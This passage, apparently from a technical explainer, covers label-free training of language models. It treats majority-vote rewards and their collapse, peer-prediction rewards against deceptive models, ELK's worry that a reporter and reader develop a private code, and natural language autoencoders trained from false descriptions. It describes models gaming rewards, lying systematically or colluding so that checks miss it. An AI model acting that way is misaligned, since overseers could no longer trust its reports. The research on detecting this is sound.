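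The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell as the majority-vote reward suddenly rose. Training with gold labels continued to improve the model. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with some incoherent text and the final answer "1", so a listener could not recover the correct answers as they could from a systematic lie.

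He et al. found the same rise and fall with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same problems. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for changing the model, and tested four rewards for confidence. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

When He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, it remained stable with 128 or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest an explanation. The training algorithm compares the rewards of the samples for each question, so once all the samples agree, they all earn 1 and the model has nothing more to learn from that question. On a small set, this soon happens for every question and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying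 questions on which the samples disagree, and giving the same answer to everything is an easy way to make them agree.

Whether training collapses also depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while another Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning remained stable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialized in mathematics stayed stable during long majority-vote training.

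A collapsed model may retain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed during majority-vote training on mathematics did much worse on mathematics tests, but about as well as before on tests of coding and general knowledge. Their intermediate reasoning remained largely structured, unlike the incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues saw. The damage therefore seems to vary between training runs, and in some it may affect the final answers more than the underlying ability.

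### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority-vote training has also produced gains that sharpening cannot explain. Wilson and colleagues cite a result from Zuo and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were right on 66.4% of MATH-500 before TTRL and 85.2% afterwards. If training only made the model's most common answer to each question more common, the majority answers would have stayed the same.

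Wilson and colleagues begin their explanation by noting that each training step combines many questions. Each question contributes a small change to the model's parameters, called a *gradient*, and the step applies their sum. In the Qwen3 models they measured, with 64 to 128 questions per step, less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions.

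A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question and matters mainly if other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred pushes of length 1 add up to a length of about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but 100 if they all point the same way. Wilson and colleagues found that the gradients from gold labels shared a direction. The errors introduced by voting were about as unrelated to one another as errors from random rewards, so they largely cancelled out.

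To test this idea, Wilson and colleagues damaged gold labels in two ways and compared each resulting update with the update from undamaged labels. They used the *cosine* between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They are estimates for very large batches, and sampling error can push them slightly above 1.

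| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with gold update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Gold labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels, flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Gold labels, flipped by length of response | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold labels, flipped by length of response | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The length rule penalized the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. It did far more harm than random flips at the same error rate because all its errors favoured short responses. The readers' reference book would do similar harm if its mistakes had a common source, such as a mistaken theory of chemistry, and less harm if they were unrelated misprints.

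Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward, using 256 questions per step. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model's majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems where it had been wrong before. This is about three times as many as sampling luck would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other questions that helped with them.

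On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training with gold labels raised it to 84.5%. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 24 percentage points for majority-vote training and 26 for gold labels.

These findings are compatible with early lock-in. Hwang and colleagues describe how repeated training on the same questions affects a model's answers to them, whereas Wilson and colleagues describe how one large batch of varied questions affects the model as a whole. He and colleagues observed both effects in one experiment. They trained a model on 32 problems, and its majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them at the start. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet the model's scores on two separate competition tests had improved.

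The cancellation result is weaker evidence about long training, because Wilson and colleagues' runs were short and the errors accumulated slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would. They expect majority voting to fail when a misconception affects many questions, or when a model sees the same questions until the errors add up. They also note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so gains in these models don't show that they learned the right answers from the votes. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, an explanation that He and colleagues cite from earlier work.

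### Repairing the vote

In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, three methods each prevented collapse. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with gold labels, took all the votes before training and never updated them, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. However, votes taken in advance can't improve as the model learns, and Wilson and colleagues found that such votes gave far less of the gold-label update than fresh votes did.

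Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, use more of the information in the votes. Their method gives some weight to every answer instead of only the winner, and penalizes all the samples if no answer has much support. It also gives less weight to questions on which the original model's answers disagreed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 problems from DAPO and averaged its accuracy over six tests:

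| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| TTRL | 42.2% |
| Easy problems only | 42.8% |
| Votes taken in advance | 43.1% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| Gold labels | 51.4% |

With a second model, RESTRAIN reached 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for gold labels. The method can help when a wrong answer leads narrowly, since the right answer still receives some weight. If nearly all the samples give the same wrong answer, other answers receive almost no weight.

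*CoRE* (2026) compares the reasoning behind each answer and lets a minority answer win if its solutions are similar enough to one another. In the simplest case, a correct group of n solutions beats a wrong group of m if its average similarity is more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as high. In the worked question, 32 samples might include 14 with the wrong answer and 11 with the right one, so the right group would need to be 1.3 times as similar. With 24 wrong and 8 right, it would need to be 3.3 times as similar. The method assumes that correct reasoning is more uniform than wrong reasoning, instead of assuming that the right answer is the most common. A widely shared misconception would violate both assumptions.

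Liao and colleagues instead use evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns each solution into a short computer program, and a code interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, the solution gets more than one vote (five in the best-performing setting). If 60% of the correct solutions in the worked question pass this check, the right answer wins as long as fewer than about 41% of the solutions with the popular wrong answer pass.

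The method beat TTRL in all 15 of Liao and colleagues' main comparisons, which covered five models and three mathematics tests. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, where a small mathematics model's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The checker didn't have to be very reliable. In three of the pairings they measured, it judged only 73% to 75% of solutions correctly. Giving extra votes to the solutions that passed the check worked better than counting only those solutions, because the checker rejected many correct ones.

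A checker that is too weak makes the vote worse. With a half-billion-parameter checker, accuracy on MATH-500 was 32.0%, compared with 34.6% for plain TTRL. The small model often copied the proposed answer into a program that only printed it, so the check repeated the original mistake.

Liao and colleagues also tested logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. TTRL lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, but adding a logic solver to check the solutions raised it to 78.5%. A solver can catch a faulty deduction or calculation, but a language model still has to translate the puzzle into constraints. If that model misreads a sentence in the same way as the model in training, the solver can confirm their shared error.

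## Fixed readers and readers trained with the reporter

Liao and colleagues added a code interpreter to majority voting, and it runs a program the same way however much the language model changes during training. Other rewards depend on how a reader interprets the reports. If the reader always takes "true" to mean true, the reward can penalize a reporter that swaps "true" and "false". But a reader that learns from the reports it scores can learn to swap them back, and then the lie doesn't lower the reporter's reward.

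### A reader with fixed expectations

In the running example, the two reporters agree on 74% of claims when both are honest. Suppose a reader forecasts the second reporter's answer to each claim. Before it sees the first reporter's answer, it gives "true" and "false" a probability of 50% each. Afterwards, it gives an 80% probability to the second reporter agreeing with the first. The first reporter's reward is the logarithm of the reader's final probability for the second reporter's actual answer, minus the logarithm of the initial 50%.

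A match earns her log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits, and a mismatch costs her 1.32. If both reporters are honest, her average reward is

0.74 × 0.68 − 0.26 × 1.32 ≈ 0.16 bits per claim.

If she alone flips her answers, only 26% of them match the other reporter's, and her average falls to −0.80. If both reporters flip their answers, matches are as common as before and her average is 0.16 again.

Suppose a developer keeps retraining the reader until its forecasts fit the reports it receives. The average reward then equals the mutual information between the two reporters' answers. If only the first reporter flips her answers, the reader learns that the two reporters differ 74% of the time, and the first reporter's reward recovers to 0.17.

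| | Fixed reader (bits) | Retrained reader (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Only the first flips | −0.80 | 0.17 |
| Both flip | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Both always say "true" | 0.68 | 0 |

The fixed reader loses a little in the first row because it predicts slightly too much agreement. In the second row, its predictions are badly wrong, and it loses almost a full bit per claim.

The last row shows a disadvantage of fixed readers. Two reporters who always say "true" match every time, so a reader that never updates its 50% starting forecast rewards them four times as much as honest reporters. A retrained reader would learn to expect "true" every time, and the first reporter's answer could not improve its forecast. Fixing the reader discourages lone flips, but it can also reward the uninformative agreement that mutual information was meant to prevent.

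### A reader that can judge the claims

Neither reader in the table can detect a joint flip, because neither has any information of its own about the claims. Suppose instead that the reader can judge each claim itself, with errors that are independent of the reporters' errors given the truth. It predicts the reports using its own judgment and both reporters' known accuracies, and it assumes they are honest. If it judges a claim probably true, it expects both to report "true", so it will assign a low probability to the reports that a joint flip produces.

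Whether that surprise lowers the reward depends on the scoring rule. The organiser could pay for the reader's final forecast, using the logarithm of the probability it gives to the second reporter's answer after seeing the first's. Or she could pay for the improvement, subtracting the score of the forecast that the reader made without the first reporter's answer. The two rules give these averages, in bits:

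| How often the reader's own judgment is right | Final forecast, both honest | Final forecast, both flip | Improvement, both honest | Improvement, both flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.83 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 70% | −0.82 | −0.85 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.78 | −1.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

With a knowledgeable reader, the first rule penalizes the joint flip, and the penalty grows with the reader's knowledge, but the second rule rewards it. The reader's initial forecast of the second reporter's flipped answers is very poor, so the first reporter's flipped answer appears to help a great deal by moving the forecast towards them. An honest answer mostly matches what the reader already predicts, so it improves the forecast less.

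### Scoring large models with a small one

Qiu and colleagues use the second rule, payment for improvement, to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. The method goes through the pairs of participants, treating one as the source and the other as the target. A further language model serves as the reader, which the paper calls an expert. It estimates the probability of the target's exact answer with and without seeing the source's answer, and the source earns

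log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Each participant's score is the sum of these amounts over all targets and readers. Readers can also earn a reward, the sum of the same two logarithms, which is highest on average when they give their real probabilities. The experiments didn't use this second reward, so the readers' parameters stayed fixed.

The reader's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions separately. It shows their answers to three earlier questions and Alice's answer to a fourth. The reader then calculates the probability of Bob's fourth answer, and that answer can be several hundred words of reasoning. The three examples let the reader adapt somewhat even though its parameters don't change. If Alice's earlier answers were all false, a capable model might infer that her fourth is false too.

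Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward. The first assumes that all participants and readers share a prior. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. But in the proof, readers adjust to the equilibrium they are in. If every participant swaps "true" and "false", a reader that forecasts as well as it can must interpret "false" as "true". The reward then equals mutual information, so permutation equilibria such as this one give the same reward as honesty, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them training will reach.

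The second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and readers instead draw their priors independently from one population. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by abandoning honesty alone, provided that the numbers of participants and readers are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. The theorem also requires changing the method slightly, to average the readers' probabilities before taking logarithms.

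For four possible answers, with I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of readers. The paper's training experiment had four participants and one reader, so the theorem doesn't explain its success. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone but not collusion.

### Recovering honesty with a tiny reader

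In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the reward did not use the answer key. The reader was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. Finally, they trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

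This restored most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues had a language model grade each answer directly and used the grades to choose the preferred answers. The damaged model recovered less with this method, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

However, three of the four copies were honest, so most of the answers the reader scored were honest. The experiment shows that a very weak reader can train a stronger model to be honest under those conditions. It doesn't show what the reward would do to a group of copies that had already started lying together.

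Qiu and colleagues also tested how a reader's size affects its ability to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. They used participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and readers with 0.135 to 7 billion. The participants in each group were copies of one model, some of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. When the participants were large, small readers generally did better than large ones, a pattern Qiu and colleagues call *inverse scaling*. Direct graders did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when that model was more than 100 times the reader's size.

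They explain this by comparing the reader to a juror. A witness adds little for a knowledgeable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. But a juror who cannot follow the subject has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony greatly improves the forecast. The table above shows the same effect. The improvement from honest reports shrinks from 0.17 bits to 0.04 bits as the reader's own accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

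The trend is uneven for individual pairs of models. With an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B as participants, the honest copy scored higher on 79% of questions when the reader had 0.36 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several readers on tasks with known answers and keeping the best one, which would make gold labels part of the method.

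### When at least half of the participants deceive

A method that favours honest answers in an honest group might only be rewarding similarity to the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive participants from different model families, and small readers still did better. The result was similar with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to.

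But the outcome changed when Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the reader, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With the 0.36-billion-parameter reader, two deceivers still scored lower than the honest participants, and the results were mixed with three. They also calculated what each participant would have scored by switching between honesty and deception while the other three stayed the same. With the small reader, honesty scored higher on the whole for every mix of participants.

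Payment for improvement could explain the large reader's results. Suppose that four reporters are each right about 85% of the time and that the reader's own judgments are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each reporter earns the sum of her rewards for helping to predict the other three:

| Number who flip every answer | Each flipper earns (bits) | Each honest reporter earns (bits) |
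|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.53 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.53 |

Here too, lying gets a higher reward than honesty once half of the group does it. A reader with no knowledge of the claims would reward both sides equally when two of the four lie, so the liars' advantage comes from the reader's knowledge.

The calculation doesn't explain why honest reports often still scored higher with the small reader when most participants deceived. This is possibly because the deceptive models weren't applying a relabelling. They were told to be wrong and convincing, and an open question has many wrong answers. Two reports with different invented falsehoods are less useful for predicting each other than two that swap the same words. The experiments therefore don't show how a small reader would score a consistent systematic lie.

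Qiu and colleagues also measured how the scores correlated with whether each answer was correct:

| Reader or grader size (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for good scores, and averaging by subject gave a stronger overall correlation of 0.50. But the correlations were negative with the two largest readers, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

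Rewarding improvement could cause this even if everyone is honest. With the original two reporters and the reader whose judgments are right 90% of the time, the first reporter's reward is 0.10 bits when both reporters agree with the reader, and their shared answer is almost always right. When both contradict the reader, her reward is 0.94 bits, but their answer is right only 80% of the time. The reward is highest for answers that surprise the reader, and answers that surprise a knowledgeable reader are more likely to be wrong.

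### Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI

Some researchers have proposed training a reader together with the reporter, so that the reader can use whatever the reporter tells it. They proposed this for a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with a diamond in a vault. An AI system protects the diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan and choosing a plan whose predicted video looks good. Under some plans, a thief would take the diamond and the camera would show a fake picture of it. To predict that picture, the system would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

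The developer therefore adds a reporter that answers questions using the predictor's activations, and trains it on cases that people can judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents as having happened. The *human simulator* infers what a person would believe after watching the video, so it would report that the diamond is safe whenever the fake is good enough to fool that person. They considered penalizing answers that are inconsistent across cases, but suspected that some dishonest strategy would always pass, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

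The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. The most common idea among the prizewinners listed in its *ELK prize results* was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In the usual version, a second model reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, and the reporter's reward increases with the accuracy of the guesses. The human simulator should do badly because its answers leave out whatever the camera doesn't show. The hope is that true statements in ordinary language are an especially simple way to convey the missing information.

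The Alignment Research Center objected that the two models could develop a private code. A reporter can convey information through its choice of words as well as through their meaning. It can also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, and the second model can learn what each answer stands for. Swapping "safe" and "stolen" in every answer would be a very simple code and would lose no information.

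Proposed fixes included removing information carried by the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Center replied that when several stories fit everything a person can observe, a model can still send a message through its choice of story. Even its answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera could become part of the code. The Center was less sure that a model could encode information this way efficiently, so it still gave prizes to proposals that failed only against this harder objection.

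### A writer and a reader that train together

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put a similar idea into practice. A *writer* receives a vector h of activations from a language model and describes it in English. A *reader* sees only the description and produces a vector of its own. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reader keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction,

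‖h − R(W(h))‖²,

where W is the writer and R the reader. In each training step, the writer earns more for descriptions from which the current reader can reconstruct h accurately, and the reader learns to reconstruct h from the writer's current descriptions.

Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Let D be any reversible code, such as a dictionary that swaps "safe" with "stolen". If the writer applies D to every description and the reader first reverses it, the reconstruction is

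R(D⁻¹(D(W(h)))) = R(W(h)),

the same as before. The coded pair earns the same reward on every vector, provided that the coded text fits within the length limit and the reader can learn to decode it.

A sudden change of code would still lower the writer's reward, because the reader doesn't adapt within a single step. The same thing happens to the reporter in the first example, whose reward drops to −0.80 when she flips alone. Once the reader has caught up, the penalty disappears. Training the two together therefore discourages abrupt changes of meaning, but gives much less protection against slow ones. It also makes the starting point important.

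Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that if both models start as unmodified copies, the writer at first produces nonsense because it has never received activations as input. In some early runs, its text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. They therefore gave both models a *warm start*. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and described what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The writer learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reader learned to do the reverse. The warm start relies on the ordinary meanings that all three models had learned in earlier training.

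During the main training, another penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discouraged the writer from drifting from ordinary language. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, in this case the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words.

The paper measures reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reader that always gives the average vector and 1 for one that reconstructs every vector exactly. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the explanations also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

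### Do the words keep their ordinary meaning?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before the reader saw them. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the writer wasn't encoding much information in its exact wording. But the test could miss a systematic lie. If a writer always wrote "safe" when it should write "stolen", a paraphrase such as "secure" would still convey the same wrong message, and a reader that had learned the swap could still decode it.

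Editing the descriptions tests their meaning more directly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words too, and had the reader turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to one ending in "mouse" or "house".

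Another experiment bears on whether the writer and reader had swapped the meanings of opposite words. A prompt asked for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and adjusting the activations to match, made the model give odd numbers more often. If the meanings had been swapped, the edit should have made even numbers more common.

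The researchers also checked how often the descriptions referred to being tested. Such references appeared in 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions, but in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. They usually became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. If the writer had swapped "test" and "real use", both patterns should have been reversed. These results support the ordinary meaning of these words, but they provide less evidence about subjects for which nobody can predict what the descriptions ought to contain.

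Individual claims are much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims about the input text with the text itself and found a "substantial rate" of false claims. This rate stayed roughly constant during training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a test by researchers in the MATS training programme in summer 2026, found that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes held up, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details.

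The reconstruction reward slightly favours true claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one did. But the difference was noisy, and some false claims also helped, especially those related to the text's real subject. In one example, a description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. A reader could still use that false claim to infer the passage's subject.

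### Starting from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the warm start matters by training the same kind of system on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Opus 4.6. In one version, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's descriptions. The main training removed the sentence completely within 100 of its 780 steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without giving the reader any information.

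In the most revealing version, the researchers asked Claude to make every statement about the text false. They later had another Claude model judge whether the trained writer's claims were true of new texts, and called the true ones "plausible":

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
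| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended with almost the same reward, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training on reconstruction also made the ordinary system less truthful, cutting its share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers two explanations. One is that the reader relied mostly on a few true details. Even when told to make everything false, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system trained only on the paragraph about that word reached 0.67. The other is that the false statements varied with the text in a regular way, so the reader could learn what each kind of falsehood indicated. Only the second resembles a systematic lie, because in the first, most of the description is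 filler that doesn't affect the reconstruction, and no listener could recover the truth from it.

The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in the original training recipe, and even its ordinary system was less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. But the ordinary system explained more of the variance, 0.70 compared with 0.61, so choosing between the two by reconstruction score would have selected the less truthful one.

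## How many gold labels are needed

In the experiment with false descriptions, the difference between the two systems appeared only when another model checked their claims against the texts. These checks take time and money, so a developer will want to know how few she needs. A handful is often enough to distinguish honesty from a relabelling if the reporter follows one rule everywhere. She needs many more if the rule changes from topic to topic, and no number of checks is enough if the reporter behaves differently on questions that people can check.

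### One rule for every question

Suppose a reporter is right on either 90% or 10% of true-or-false claims, and the developer initially thinks both equally likely. She verifies one claim to get a gold label. If the report matches the label, she accepts all the reports, and otherwise she reverses them all. She makes the wrong choice only if she picked one of the 10% of claims on which a mostly right reporter is wrong or a mostly wrong reporter is right, so her chance of error is 10%.

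With three gold labels she can go by the majority. She is then wrong only if at least two of the three claims are exceptions, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

With five labels, at least three must be exceptions:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

An even number of labels is no better than one fewer. After two labels, for example, her chance of error is still 10%, because she keeps her first reading if the labels agree and has to toss a coin if they don't.

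The same calculation for less accurate reporters gives much larger numbers:

| Reporter is right on | Error with 1 label | With 3 | With 5 | Labels for an error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 5 |
| 80% or 20% | 20% | 10% | 5.8% | 13 |
| 60% or 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | about 130 |
| 55% or 45% | 45% | 43% | 41% | about 540 |

For a reporter with accuracy p, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − ½)². When p is already close to 50%, halving its distance from 50% therefore about quadruples the number. At exactly 50%, the honest reports are no more accurate than their reversal.

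With more than two possible answers, the developer has more relabellings to rule out. Suppose there are ten equally common categories and the reports are free of errors apart from an unknown relabelling. One gold label then settles what one of the reporter's ten words means. Once the developer has seen nine categories, she knows the tenth by elimination. If she picks questions at random, the first label always shows her a new category, the second does so with probability 9/10, the third new one comes with probability 8/10 per label, and so on. An event with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average, so the expected total is

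10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/2 ≈ 19.3 labels.

She can do better by looking at the reports before choosing what to verify. If she picks one question from each of nine groups of identical reports, nine labels are always enough to choose among the 3,628,800 relabellings.

### Naming the groups

Statisticians met this problem in *semi-supervised learning*, where a program learns to classify things from many unlabelled examples and a few labelled ones. The unlabelled examples can reveal groups in the data, and the labelled ones show which label belongs to each group.

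*On the exponential value of labeled samples* (Castelli and Cover, 1995) studies the case of two classes where the learner already knows exactly how common each class is and how its members are distributed, and lacks only the classes' names. The learner then has to choose between two hypotheses, as in the 90-or-10 example. Without any labels, the developer in that example would be right about half of the claims. After one label, she has a 90% chance of using the correct reading, and her overall error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. Three labels reduce it to 12.2% and five to 10.7%. It can't go below 10%, because the reporter's own mistakes remain, but the excess over 10% shrinks by about two-thirds with every two further labels, which is the exponential value in the paper's title.

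The assumptions are strong. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, dropped all of them. They allow any number of classes K, and the groups that the program finds may match the true classes only roughly. Their simplest method takes a majority vote of the gold labels within each group. It succeeds if the right class is the most common one in every group, and the number of labels it needs depends on the *gap* Δ between the right class's share of a group and the runner-up's. If the groups are equally large, it finds the correct names with probability at least 1 − δ, given

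K × ln(K/δ) × (1 + 18/Δ²)

labels. For ten classes, a gap of 0.8 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,500. The formula is useful mainly for how it scales. The factor K × ln K is the same as in the ten-category example, which mathematicians know as the *coupon collector's problem*, and the factor 1/Δ² reflects the same difficulty as a reporter whose accuracy is near 50%.

In practice far fewer labels can be enough. Dan and colleagues tested their methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing 10% of the gold labels to wrong ones. Their better method, which gives more weight to examples that are typical of a group, almost always named all ten digits correctly from fewer than 40 labels. The experiment tested only the naming step, though, because the researchers had built the ten groups from digits whose identity they knew.

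Dan and colleagues also prove a bound on the final error rate. Part of the bound depends on how badly the groups fit the true classes, and using more gold labels to name the groups cannot remove that part. The two readers of one bad reference book are an extreme case. Enough gold labels would establish that their answers are better than the reversed ones, but the readers would still be wrong on 41% of claims.

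### Measuring accuracy takes thousands

A developer often wants to know how accurate a reporter is, as well as which way to read it. This takes far more labels. If the true accuracy is 90%, an estimate based on n gold labels typically misses it by

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n),

which is about 9 percentage points for 10 labels, 3 points for 100 and 0.3 points for 10,000. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. To be 95% sure of landing within one point of the truth, the developer needs about 3,500. Five were enough to choose the right reading with more than 99% confidence.

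The developer might hope to save labels by having a language model judge most of the answers. One way to do this without trusting the judge is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. She averages the judge's scores over many answers and has people score a small random sample of answers. She then takes the human score minus the judge's score for each answer in that sample, and adds the average of these differences to the judge's average.

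This correction works even on a judge that lies systematically. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. The judge's average is 10%, the human scores in the sample are 80 points higher on average, and adding that difference gives a corrected estimate of 90%. A refined version of the method also chooses how much weight to give the judge. It would give this judge a negative weight, making the estimate as good as it would be with an honest judge.

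Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many gold labels such methods can save. For right-or-wrong scores and randomly chosen labels, they prove that no unbiased method can stretch the labels by more than a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Because ρ is squared, a judge and its exact reverse are equally valuable.

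Suppose the second reporter in the running example judges the first by marking an answer right whenever it matches her own. She is right on 80% of claims, the first reporter is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Then ρ² is 0.17 and the factor is 1.2, so the developer still needs about 2,900 gold labels, down from 3,500.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's scores are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers it judges. Such a judge can save at most half of the labels. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge mis-scores 100. The most useful such judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and the number of labels needed falls by a factor of 1.8. The least useful one approves every answer. It also agrees with the gold scores 90% of the time but saves no labels,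 so a high rate of agreement with human graders is a poor measure of a judge's value.

An uncorrected judge can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 840 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models also answer those 840 correctly, but the first gets 880 right in total and the second gets 920. On the 160 questions the judge gets wrong, a model matches the judge only by being wrong too. The first model is wrong on 120 of these and the second on 80, so the judge gives the first model 960 points and the second 920.

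Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of gold labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' responses. With right-or-wrong judgments, the factor was below two, often well below, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helped somewhat. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging a model 5% less accurate than itself, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5.

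The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes one-tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of up to 20. Developers may have such judges for older models or for tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. They are least likely to have one for a new model that is better than any available judge.

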